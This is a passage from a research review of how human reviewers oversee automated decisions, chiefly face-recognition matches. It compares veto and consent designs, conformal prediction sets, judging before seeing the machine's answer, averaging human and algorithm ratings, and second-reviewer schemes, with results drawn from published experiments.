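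Operators wrongly destroyed eight targets, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. In a longer report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) say that the veto group did best on several measures but destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The veto group also did best on questions about what was currently happening, though the difference was only marginally significant. This was probably because its members had more time to watch. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these operators showed automation bias, and that a veto may be unsuitable where a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

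The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The levels of automation did not differ significantly in wrongly destroyed targets. The manual group, which fired every weapon itself, also made more of these mistakes than the two groups in between, and trust in automatic firing can't explain that difference. No group worked under management by consent as the scale defines it. The closest was a group that received suggestions from the computer but had to act on them itself. It scored worst in the busy session, but mainly because a display of future bottlenecks led people to request too many schedule changes, so its score is little evidence about the effect of asking for approval.

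### When disagreeing takes more work

In a veto design, agreeing requires no action, while disagreeing takes at least a click, and much more if the reviewer also has to write a justification or start a new search. Olson cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. He counts this as a limit on the pilot's authority, because the pilot is free to disagree but acting on the disagreement takes a lot of work.

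In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether the figure above each table, which an AI had supposedly extracted, was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

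The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

This looks like the change of criterion that labels produce in face matching. The extra work made people less willing to say "incorrect", with little sign that it made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. If reviewers instead had to describe the features that two faces share before accepting a match, they would probably accept fewer matches, both false and true.

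Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, so that some people judge the AI's answers and others correct the rejected ones. In face matching, a reviewer could reject a candidate with one click and leave the follow-up to a colleague.

Effort mattered much less than how difficult the error was. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Neither did starting with three correct figures instead of three wrong ones, although a whole round of correct labels did increase reliance in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment. Attitudes toward AI had a clearer effect. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favorably accepted more wrong figures and were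 less accurate.

Everyone in the experiment had to choose an answer, so it tests whether the effort of disagreeing matters, but not whether the default does. Ten tables may also be too few to show how extra work affects someone near the end of a long shift.

### When a veto is the better design

A confirm design also delays every match until somebody answers, which can be too late for a live alert. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, mostly because it kept the pilot in control. But pilots leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was high or the task was less critical. In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point. The survey recorded the pilots' preferences, which may differ from what works best.

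Acting unless told no may not save reviewers much work. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which people took longer to plan drone routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking an imperfect aid. A veto design saves a reviewer the click on "yes", but comparing two faces properly takes as long as before. If the design greatly reduces the workload, reviewers are probably skipping comparisons.

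Acting without a reviewer's approval does little harm when nearly every proposal is right and a false match has minor consequences. The formula above implies that the automated border gate described earlier, which would wrongly accept about one traveller in a million, should open without waiting for an officer unless letting in one impostor is as bad as about a million needless delays. For the watchlist camera, where six of every seven alerts are false, acting unless told no makes sense only if missing someone on the list is much worse than stopping the wrong person.

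An agency might therefore want a veto for some matches and confirmation for others, but reviewers could confuse the two. In two later experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun think people in the mixed conditions sometimes acted on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. A reviewer who switches between the two designs could likewise leave a doubtful match unanswered, thinking nothing will happen until someone approves it.

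## Does offering several answers reduce deference in other tasks?

Showing people several proposals instead of one might make them compare the options rather than follow the machine's first choice. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with pilots and image labelers, usually in tasks that always have a right answer.

### An early suggestion in flight planning

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, but a computer-generated route was already on the screen when each case began. All three groups had the same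 weather data.

In the first case, pilots who got a route from the computer looked at fewer alternatives. Everyone went north of the storm, but nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's path, which ran close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes did, and six stayed farther away. Layton and colleagues attribute this to sketching, which required pilots to zoom in on the map to choose the next leg. At that scale, the gap between the route and the storm was obvious. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine.

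In the third case, the computer's route was poor because the software treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten sketchers chose this route, compared with three of the pilots who could ask for a route and four of those who saw it from the start. With groups this small, a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3 on Fisher's exact test).

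Nine of the ten pilots who saw the bad route from the start worked out at least two different kinds of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them produced the better western route but rejected it only because of moderate turbulence near its end, and chose the computer's suggestion instead. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots judged the alternative more strictly than the computer's suggestion, so having it on the screen did not stop them from choosing the bad route. A reviewer with a candidate list could make the same mistake by ruling out the lower-ranked faces over one visible difference and keeping the first by default.

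The computer's suggestions also prevented errors. In the second case, four sketchers flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 19 went north.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion was poor.

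### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

A display can also give information without recommending an action. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches, most of them with ice building up on the wings or tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display*, which showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display*, which gave instructions for responding. The information was right 70% of the time.

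Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when accurate but harmed their performance when inaccurate. In one comparison, pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Errors were especially harmful on the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

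This experiment compared two kinds of single answer from a machine, a diagnosis and an instruction. The pilots also could do little to check a diagnosis of ice on the tail, because they cannot see the tail from the cockpit, whereas a face reviewer can look at both pictures. In face matching, the closest equivalent of a status display is probably a similarity score without a verdict. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, such a score produced less bias towards "match" than a verdict did.

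### How a prediction set is built

Image-labelling research more closely resembles the choice between one answer and several. The model gives a *prediction set*, which contains every label it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, instead of a single label. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works with any trained model but requires some *calibration* cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model.

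Suppose a model sorts photographs into dogs, wolves and foxes, and its operator accepts an error rate of 20%. The operator runs it on nine calibration photographs and notes the probability it gave to the right label each time:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

Subtracting each number from 1 gives an error score, from 0.05 for the first photograph to 0.90 for the last. With *n* calibration cases and an error rate of α, the cutoff is the score at this position, counting from the smallest:

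⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8

The eighth-smallest score is 0.70. A label enters the set if its error score is at most 0.70, which means the model gives it a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new photograph 0.85 for fox, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for wolf, the set is {fox}. If it gives 0.45 for dog, 0.35 for wolf and 0.20 for fox, the set is {dog, wolf}. With four or more labels, the set can also be empty, because they can all score below 0.30.

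If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, the error score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The set includes the true label if that score is among the eight lowest, so the chance is 8 in 10. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

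### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over cases. Suppose the sets contain the right label 95% of the time for the easiest three-quarters of the photographs and 35% of the time for the hardest quarter. The average is still 80% (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35), but someone looking at a hard photograph should trust the set much less than that.

People can easily miss this distinction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that if a set at 95% confidence contains two diseases, the patient has one of them with 95% probability. This is true on average but may be false for that patient. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that the average may not hold for subgroups such as the cases with large sets. Yet in their experiment on emotions, they told participants on screen each time that the set had a 92% probability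 of containing the answer.

Some methods keep the error rate fairly even across set sizes. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) checked 25,000 ordinary images and found that sets of different sizes contained the right label between about 95% and 98% of the time. But even when sets of a given size usually contain the right label, they can be much less reliable for some groups of images, such as very dark ones.

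### Do people do better with a set?

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on 450 people with three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to contain the right label about as often as the lists of three did. All possible labels stayed on the screen, so people could choose one outside the set.

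| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top label right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Right label among the top three | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Right label in the conformal set | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| People chose from the top three | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| People chose from the conformal set | 95% | 92% | 99% |

Conformal sets led to significantly higher accuracy than lists of three labels on all the tasks. On the emotion task, for example, people got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The sets were smaller on average, and their size showed how uncertain the model was, but the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The improvement was largest when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up with larger sets for the emotion task, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly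 because fewer sets had just one label.

People gained most when the model effectively gave them one answer, which it did when it was most confident. This finding does not fit well with the idea that several answers are better than one. However, Cresswell and colleagues could not test whether a set is better than a single recommendation, because they had no group that always saw only the model's top label.

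People also seldom rejected the whole set. They chose from a conformal set about as often as such sets contained the right label. These averages don't show whether people judged well when to trust a set, because they may have rejected sets that contained the right label and chosen from sets that didn't. Participants also saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the sets were, whereas passport officers seldom find out whether they were right.

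On emotions and names, people given a conformal set were still less accurate than the model's top label. The emotion sets contained the right label 91.8% of the time, but in about a third of all emotion trials, people chose a wrong label even though the right one was in their set.

Zhang and colleagues did compare conformal sets with a single recommendation. They gave 600 people 16 images each and showed them no prediction, the top label, the top ten labels or a conformal set. Four of the images were ordinary and 12 were badly degraded, for example by blur or simulated snow. On the ordinary images, people did worse with conformal sets than with the top label or the top ten labels, or at best about as well. On the degraded images, where the model's top labels were much less reliable, conformal sets had some advantage, especially small sets.

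The two studies found different results for ordinary images partly because they compared conformal sets with different displays. Cresswell and colleagues listed the top three labels without their order or probabilities, so only the conformal sets indicated the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues showed the model's probability beside each label in their top-one and top-ten displays. On ordinary images, those probabilities were fairly accurate and more informative than the size of a set.

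Zhang and colleagues' sets could also be very long. More than half of the 25,000 ordinary images had sets with at most one label, but about 5% had over 100. A long list may still give a clue to someone who has no idea what a blurred picture shows, but for anyone else it mostly adds reading. They also found that people tended to rely too heavily on predictions even when the model's confidence was misleading.

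### When the right answer is missing

A person who treats a prediction set as a complete list of possibilities will always be wrong when the right answer is outside it. In 2023, Straitouri and colleagues proposed allowing people to choose only from the set, which makes this error unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues describe a later experiment with 16 labels, in which Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people who had to choose from the set tended to be more accurate than people who could choose any label, provided the model was well calibrated.

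Restricting people to the labels in the set helps if they overrule sets that contain the right label more often than they correct sets that don't. Suppose 95 of 100 sets contain the right label, and people who are free to choose any label wrongly reject eight of those sets but find the right label themselves in two of the other five cases. Restricting them loses those two correct answers, but overall accuracy still rises if they then get at least three of the eight right. Their accuracy can never exceed 95%, however, because no reviewer can catch the errors in the five cases where the right label is missing.

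Sterz and colleagues describe another version, in which the system acts without a person when the set contains one label, and a person chooses only when it contains several. This saves the most work but removes human review from every case where the model is confidently wrong.

Newer work mostly refines prediction sets or extends their use. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces more single-label sets while keeping the same average guarantee. That fits what helped people in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, but it could also leave more of the wrong sets with one confident-looking answer. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) adapts prediction sets to teams of experts, and *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) limits people's options when they make a sequence of decisions.

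A more basic problem is that a set comes with no guidance on how to choose from it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not fully defined. In the earlier example, {dog, wolf} could mean that both are equally likely or that a dog is far more likely. One person might use the set to narrow down the options, while another might decide first and then check whether their answer is in it. The person who decides first at least has an independent judgement to compare with the machine's.

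### Searching a database that may hold no match

Face search already has something close to a conformal set, because an agency can choose a similarity threshold for a given miss rate. For a 5% miss rate, it runs test searches for people who are in its database and sets a threshold that 95% of the true matches' scores reach. If it then lists everyone who scores at or above the threshold, the list will include the true match in about 95% of searches for people in the database.

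But the guarantee doesn't cover searches for people who are not in the database. If only a fifth of searches have a true match, the right person will be on 19% of all lists. Every face on the other lists will belong to somebody else. An empty list would be the best result for a search with no true match, but the guarantee doesn't specify how often that happens.

An agency could add "no match" as a possible answer, but a guarantee that holds only on average can then be useless. If one passport application in 400 were fraudulent, a system that always answered "no match" would meet a 99% guarantee without catching any fraud. The agency would need separate guarantees for searches where the person is in the database and searches where they are not. Zhang and colleagues mention conformal methods that could help, because they aim for a chosen error rate within each class. A reviewer might then see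 "this man or nobody", which would describe the result of a weak search more accurately than a list of eight faces.

The calibration searches would also have to resemble the real ones. A threshold based on clear custody photographs comes with no guarantee for blurred CCTV stills. On Zhang and colleagues' degraded images, the sets still contained the right label fairly often but were much larger. With faces, that would mean longer candidate lists, and an extra face can do more harm than an extra label.

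The variable length of the lists seems worth borrowing. A search could return one face when it scores far above the rest and several when the scores are close, instead of always returning eight. This could spare reviewers some lookalikes, but a single high-scoring face might still be a lookalike if the person being sought isn't in the database. Reviewers who had learned that short lists are usually right might be especially ready to accept it. The labelling experiments could not test for that error, because every picture had a right label that people could choose.

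## Should the reviewer judge before seeing the machine's answer?

Reviewers can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. An agency can therefore ask for an independent judgement, whether its reviewers confirm one match or choose among several. It can have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the machine's, or keep the machine's answer hidden and combine the two answers with a formula. It can also have a second reviewer repeat the comparison without knowing the first result.

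### Recording an answer first

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether judging first protects people from a machine's mistakes in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They gave 150 Spanish adults three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. About half saw a fictitious AI's rating before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards. The AI's rating was consistent with the witness statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

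In the third case, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. Most of that advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them were then right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Few people in either group adopted the AI's rating (25 of 150). Judging by the counts, most of those who went wrong chose "medium", much as a face reviewer might change "no match" to "inconclusive".

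People also answered first in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, and wrong verdicts from the machine likewise lowered their accuracy. The first answer is therefore most useful if the agency keeps it and acts on it, for example by sending a colleague every case where it conflicts with the machine's answer. The agency can also use the first answers to measure how well its reviewers judge without help.

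If reviewers' first answers were final, they could not benefit from the AI's advice when it was correct. In the two cases where the AI in Agudo and colleagues' study was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen its rating judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

### When people cling to their first answer

People who have already given an answer may also pay too little attention to the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. When their first answer conflicted with the AI's, they revised it about 5% of the time.

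The radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start did defer to them. The software flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. These radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% among radiologists who judged first. The X-rays presumably showed nearly as much evidence just below the threshold as just above it, so the flag probably caused much of the larger jump.

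Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer first, 90% for those who judged first and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings that experts seldom dispute, radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. An agency might still prefer judging first if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds.

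Radiologists who had judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, although that is when a second opinion would be most useful. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons people resist changing their minds, including a tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already decided.

### Letting a formula combine the two

If a formula combines the reviewer's judgment with the machine's, the reviewer never has to decide how far to trust the machine. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 184 people 20 pairs of photographs, chosen because people and older algorithms found them very hard. The 57 forensic facial examiners had three months and could use their own laboratory tools. Everyone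 rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers converted each algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with a person's ratings.

They measured accuracy, as in Yuen's study, by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching one. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68, and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's gave a median of 1.0, significantly better than averaging two examiners' ratings. An older algorithm, no better than the students, did not improve the examiners' results.

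The perfect AUC rests on only 96 comparisons of 12 matching pairs with eight non-matching pairs, and the best algorithm had already ranked about 92 of them correctly. It also shows only that some cutoff would separate the matches from the non-matches, whereas an agency would have to choose its cutoff before knowing the answers. NIST noted at the time that forensic casework did not combine examiners and algorithms this way and that the study had not tested the method in operation. The algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

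### Why averaging needs different mistakes

Suppose a reviewer and two machines rate four pairs on the same scale, where a positive number means "match". Each gets three of the four right.

| Pair | Reviewer | Machine A | Average with A | Machine B | Average with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, similar photographs | +2 | +3 | +2.5 | +3 | +2.5 |
| Same person, ten years apart | **−1** | +2 | +0.5 | **−2** | **−1.5** |
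| Different people | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Different people, lookalikes | −2 | **+1** | −0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

(Wrong answers are in bold.)

Averaging the reviewer's ratings with machine A's gives the right answer on all four pairs because the reviewer and machine A make different mistakes. Machine B makes the same mistake as the reviewer, so averaging does not correct it. Averaging also requires the wrong rating to be less certain than the right one. If the reviewer had rated the second pair −3, the average with machine A would have been −0.5, which is wrong.

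The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. Let *r* be the reviewer's d′, *m* the machine's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If their errors are equally variable, the simple average has

d′ = (r + m) ÷ √(2 + 2ρ)

If two judges each have a d′ of 2, averaging their judgments gives a d′ of 2.83 when their errors are unrelated, 2.31 when the correlation is 0.5, and only 2 when they always err together. Averaging can still improve on the machine alone when the reviewer is less accurate, but the reviewer's d′ must be more than 41% of the machine's if their errors are unrelated, and more than 73% if the correlation is 0.5.

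There is some reason to expect people and algorithms to err differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared examiners, algorithms and "super-recognisers", who are untrained people with exceptional face-matching ability. It found similar accuracy but very different patterns of response. The super-recognisers decided quickly and leaned towards "same person", the examiners were slow and favoured neither answer, and the algorithms differed from both groups.

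### How accurate does the reviewer have to be?

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, analysed the 2018 data again, along with an earlier test in which 73 people judged 84 pairs. They found that averaging helped most when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. In the 84-pair test, the machine's AUC was 0.947, and averaging usually improved on it when the person scored at least 0.855. In the 20-pair test, the machine scored 0.958 and the cutoff for people was 0.770. Converted to d′, these cutoffs are about 65% and 43% of the machine's sensitivity, within the range the formula above gives for moderately related or unrelated errors.

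Averaging each person's answers with the machine's raised the mean AUC to 0.962 in the 84-pair test, but about a quarter of these person-machine combinations were worse than the machine alone. In the 20-pair test, which included students and fingerprint examiners, the mean was 0.944, below the machine's score. Using the machine's answer alone whenever the person was too inaccurate gave means of 0.969 and 0.975, respectively.

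The improvement would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on these data and measured people's accuracy on the same pairs, whereas an agency would have to test its reviewers beforehand. The machines were also from 2015 and 2017. As machines become more accurate, fewer reviewers can improve the result through a simple average, so with today's machines, including most reviewers might make the result worse on clear photographs. A formula could give weaker reviewers less weight, but this also requires knowing each reviewer's accuracy.

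Even so, a formula may be better than showing people the machine's answer and letting them decide. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person with the algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, as in the experiments with visible labels described earlier.

### Adding a second reviewer

Such a formula needs ratings and scores on a common scale. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs only yes-or-no answers. A person and a machine decide independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides. In six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and criminal rearrest, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements.

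In Carragher and Hancock's first face-matching experiment, people alone got 75.5% right and the system got 97.6%. If their errors were unrelated, a rough calculation suggests that the tree would get about 93% right and need a second person for about a quarter of the pairs. That is better than the 83.5% people achieved when they could see the system's verdict, but worse than the system alone. The true figure would probably be lower, since two people tend to misjudge the same faces. The second person would also see only the pairs on which the first person and the machine disagreed, so any errors those two shared would go uncorrected.

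The tree would also work badly in single-match review. The machine has already labelled every pair on the screen a match, so the reviewer can disagree only by rejecting one. A second reviewer would then see only rejected matches, and a match would go forward if either person accepted it. This would let more matches through than a single review, while requiring both people to accept would let fewer through. The table applies the Sydney passport officers' error rates to the earlier example of a live camera with five true alerts and 30 false ones, assuming that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated.

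| Rule | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 94% | 14% | 53% |
| Either of two says yes | 99.6% | 26% | 39% |
| Both say yes | 88% | 2% | 88% |

The last row is too favourable because a close lookalike may well fool both reviewers. If the second reviewer accepted half of the false matches the first had accepted, the positive predictive value would be about 68%.

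The second reviewer should not know what the first decided, because Howard and colleagues found that a label supposedly from a person sways people about as much as one from a computer. Professionals can be swayed too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites another in which examiners tended to abandon their own earlier matches when they believed the prints came from a known misidentification.

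A colleague's opinion may be harder to overrule than a machine's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers' odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the reading came from an AI as when it came from a person.

Keeping the reviewers apart does not seem to reduce accuracy. *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test* (O'Toole, 2020) reports that pairs who discussed the faces did better than individuals, but no better than the average of two people's separate ratings.

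### Examining the probe before the candidates

Even without a score or a colleague's opinion, the candidate's photograph can change how a reviewer sees the probe. A dark patch on a CCTV still may look like a scar once the reviewer has seen a candidate with a scar. *Linear sequential unmasking*, a procedure from forensic science, is meant to prevent this by having the examiner study the evidence from the crime before seeing the suspect's material.

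*Biased and Biasing* connects the procedure to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Government inspectors found that circular reasoning had played a part, and the FBI laboratory responded by paying more attention to the order of examination. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that also orders other information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

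Before any candidate appears, a face reviewer could likewise write down the probe's usable features and the parts too blurred to judge. These notes would make it easier to notice when a candidate's photograph has changed the reviewer's reading of the probe. But they might leave out the small detail that separates the right person from a lookalike, so the reviewer would need to be able to add to them later, and the agency could log those additions.

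With a candidate list, the reviewer could choose from shuffled faces first and see the algorithm's ranking afterwards. The reviewer would still get the information in the ranking, but it wouldn't guide the first search. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), a theoretical study, gives a reason to delay the ranking. In its model, a person who takes the algorithm's order as the truth before choosing always does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the list is. Real reviewers presumably don't trust a ranking that completely.

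### Can a reviewer of search results be blind?

Even with scores and ranks hidden, a reviewer who sees a probe next to a custody photograph knows that the machine's search found them similar, which works like the label "same". To remove that clue, the agency would have to mix in pairs that the machine had rejected. If these made up half of the pairs, seeing a pair would no longer reveal the machine's answer, but reviewers would have twice as many to judge. If they made up a tenth, reviewers could still assume that the machine had proposed nearly every pair they saw.

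The rejected pairs would also have to look plausible. Reviewers would immediately tell two random strangers apart, so the agency might use pairs that scored just below the threshold or that a different algorithm rated as similar.

Adding pairs also changes how often reviewers see a true match, which can shift their standard for declaring one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about AI that sorts X-rays by risk, because radiologists may change their standard when they know a list contains more cancers than usual. Extra non-matching pairs could make passport officers more alert to impostors but could make reviewers of live alerts too strict, unless the agency also added some known matches.

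Averaging has a related problem with search results. All the faces on a candidate list have high scores, including the wrong ones, so the scores are less useful for identifying the true match. Adding the same score to the reviewer's rating would push the decision back towards the machine's mistake. A different algorithm could provide a more independent score, provided that it did not also give high scores to the same lookalikes.

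A second reviewer can guess the first result in the same way. If an agency forwards only the matches that the first reviewer accepted, the second reviewer knows that the first said yes. Blind review therefore requires including some rejected matches in the second reviewer's queue too.

### Cost and delay

Recording an answer first may take little extra time. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the two groups of radiologists spent about the same time on each X-ray (medians of 139 and 152 seconds), though individual speeds varied too much to rule out a modest difference. But *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, cites several studies in which radiologists worked faster and performed only slightly worse when they could see the software's results from the start.

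A second reviewer adds work. In the live-camera example, the first reviewer accepts about nine of the 35 alerts. If the second reviewer checked only those nine, the number of comparisons would rise by about 25%, while mixing them with nine rejected alerts would raise it by about 51%.

Hospitals where two people already read every image can save work by replacing one of them with a machine. In one programme described in the breast-screening study, this cut human readings by 41%, although disagreements that needed another opinion rose by 11%. In a separate trial, they rose by 38%. An agency with only one reviewer per match has no second reading to replace, so independent review would add to its workload.

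An agency usually has time to get a second opinion on a retrospective search, but for a live alert it may have to settle for one quick judgement made before the score appears.

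## Which other interface features help reviewers catch machine errors?

An agency that has chosen between single-match review and a candidate list still has to decide what else to show on the screen, which answers to offer and who should do the reviewing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues (2020), in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough*, report that even minor interface changes altered people's behaviour in their own face recognition studies, and that designers had no generally agreed guidelines. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) compared people who had an algorithm's help with several models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the algorithm's. People performed most like the least efficient models, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

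### More discerning or just more suspicious?

A feature that halves the share of false matches reviewers accept may have raised their sensitivity (d′) or only made their criterion stricter. The Sydney passport officers accepted 94% of valid photographs and 14% of fraudulent ones, which gives a d′ of 2.6. If a feature cut false acceptances to 7% only by making the officers stricter, d′ would stay the same and they would accept 88% of valid photographs. If they still accepted 94%, d′ would have risen to about 3.0. An experiment on a new feature therefore has to measure reviewers' decisions both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

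General distrust can still be useful. With the live camera that raises five true alerts and 30 false ones, the stricter officers would raise the positive predictive value from 53% to 68% and miss about 0.3 more true matches. But at a passport desk, the same strictness would stop six more honest travellers in every hundred.

### Scores and ranks

The feature tested most directly on faces is replacing the machine's verdict with a similarity score. Mueller and colleagues found that with scores, people were less inclined to answer "match" but about equally able to tell matches from non-matches.

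Seeing the score also affected people's certainty. Participants rated each pair from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same") before and after seeing the machine's answer, and Mueller and colleagues expressed each change as a share of the largest possible one. Moving from 4 to 5, for example, covers half the distance to 6. When people saw scores, the size and direction of the change correlated with the score (0.68 on matching pairs and 0.63 on non-matching ones). There was no such correlation when people saw verdicts, and they became too confident about the pairs for which the algorithm's result was least certain. An agency that sends doubtful matches to a second reviewer would want to avoid this overconfidence.

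The algorithm made no errors on these faces, though, and in experiments by Carragher and Hancock and by Kokje and colleagues, scores shown next to a verdict did not help people catch wrong verdicts. A score also does not distinguish a true match from a twin or other rare lookalike whom the algorithm rates just as highly. People may also think a face looks more similar because its score is high, as they did with the random scores in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

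Hiding or shuffling ranks should spread a reviewer's attention more evenly over the list. In Dror and colleagues' fingerprint experiments, a print's position in the list affected how long examiners looked at it, but shuffling had mixed effects on their errors. None of the face experiments described so far compared a ranked list with the same list shuffled.

Shuffling the candidates removes useful information when the right person is on the list. In the South Wales searches, the first candidate was about 18 times as likely to be the match as an average candidate in positions two to ten. In the earlier model, where true matches have an average similarity of 2 and other faces 0, a reviewer who used this information perfectly would prefer the first candidate unless another looked better by more than ln(18) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4. But every list has a first candidate, even when the right person is absent,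 so reviewers can't use rank to judge whether the list contains a match.

### "None of these" and "cannot decide"

Without a "none of these" option, every search for someone who isn't in the database would end in a false match. Even with this option, White and colleagues' participants picked somebody on about half of the lists that didn't include the target. The researchers did not vary whether the option was available or how prominent it was, so the size of its effect is unknown.

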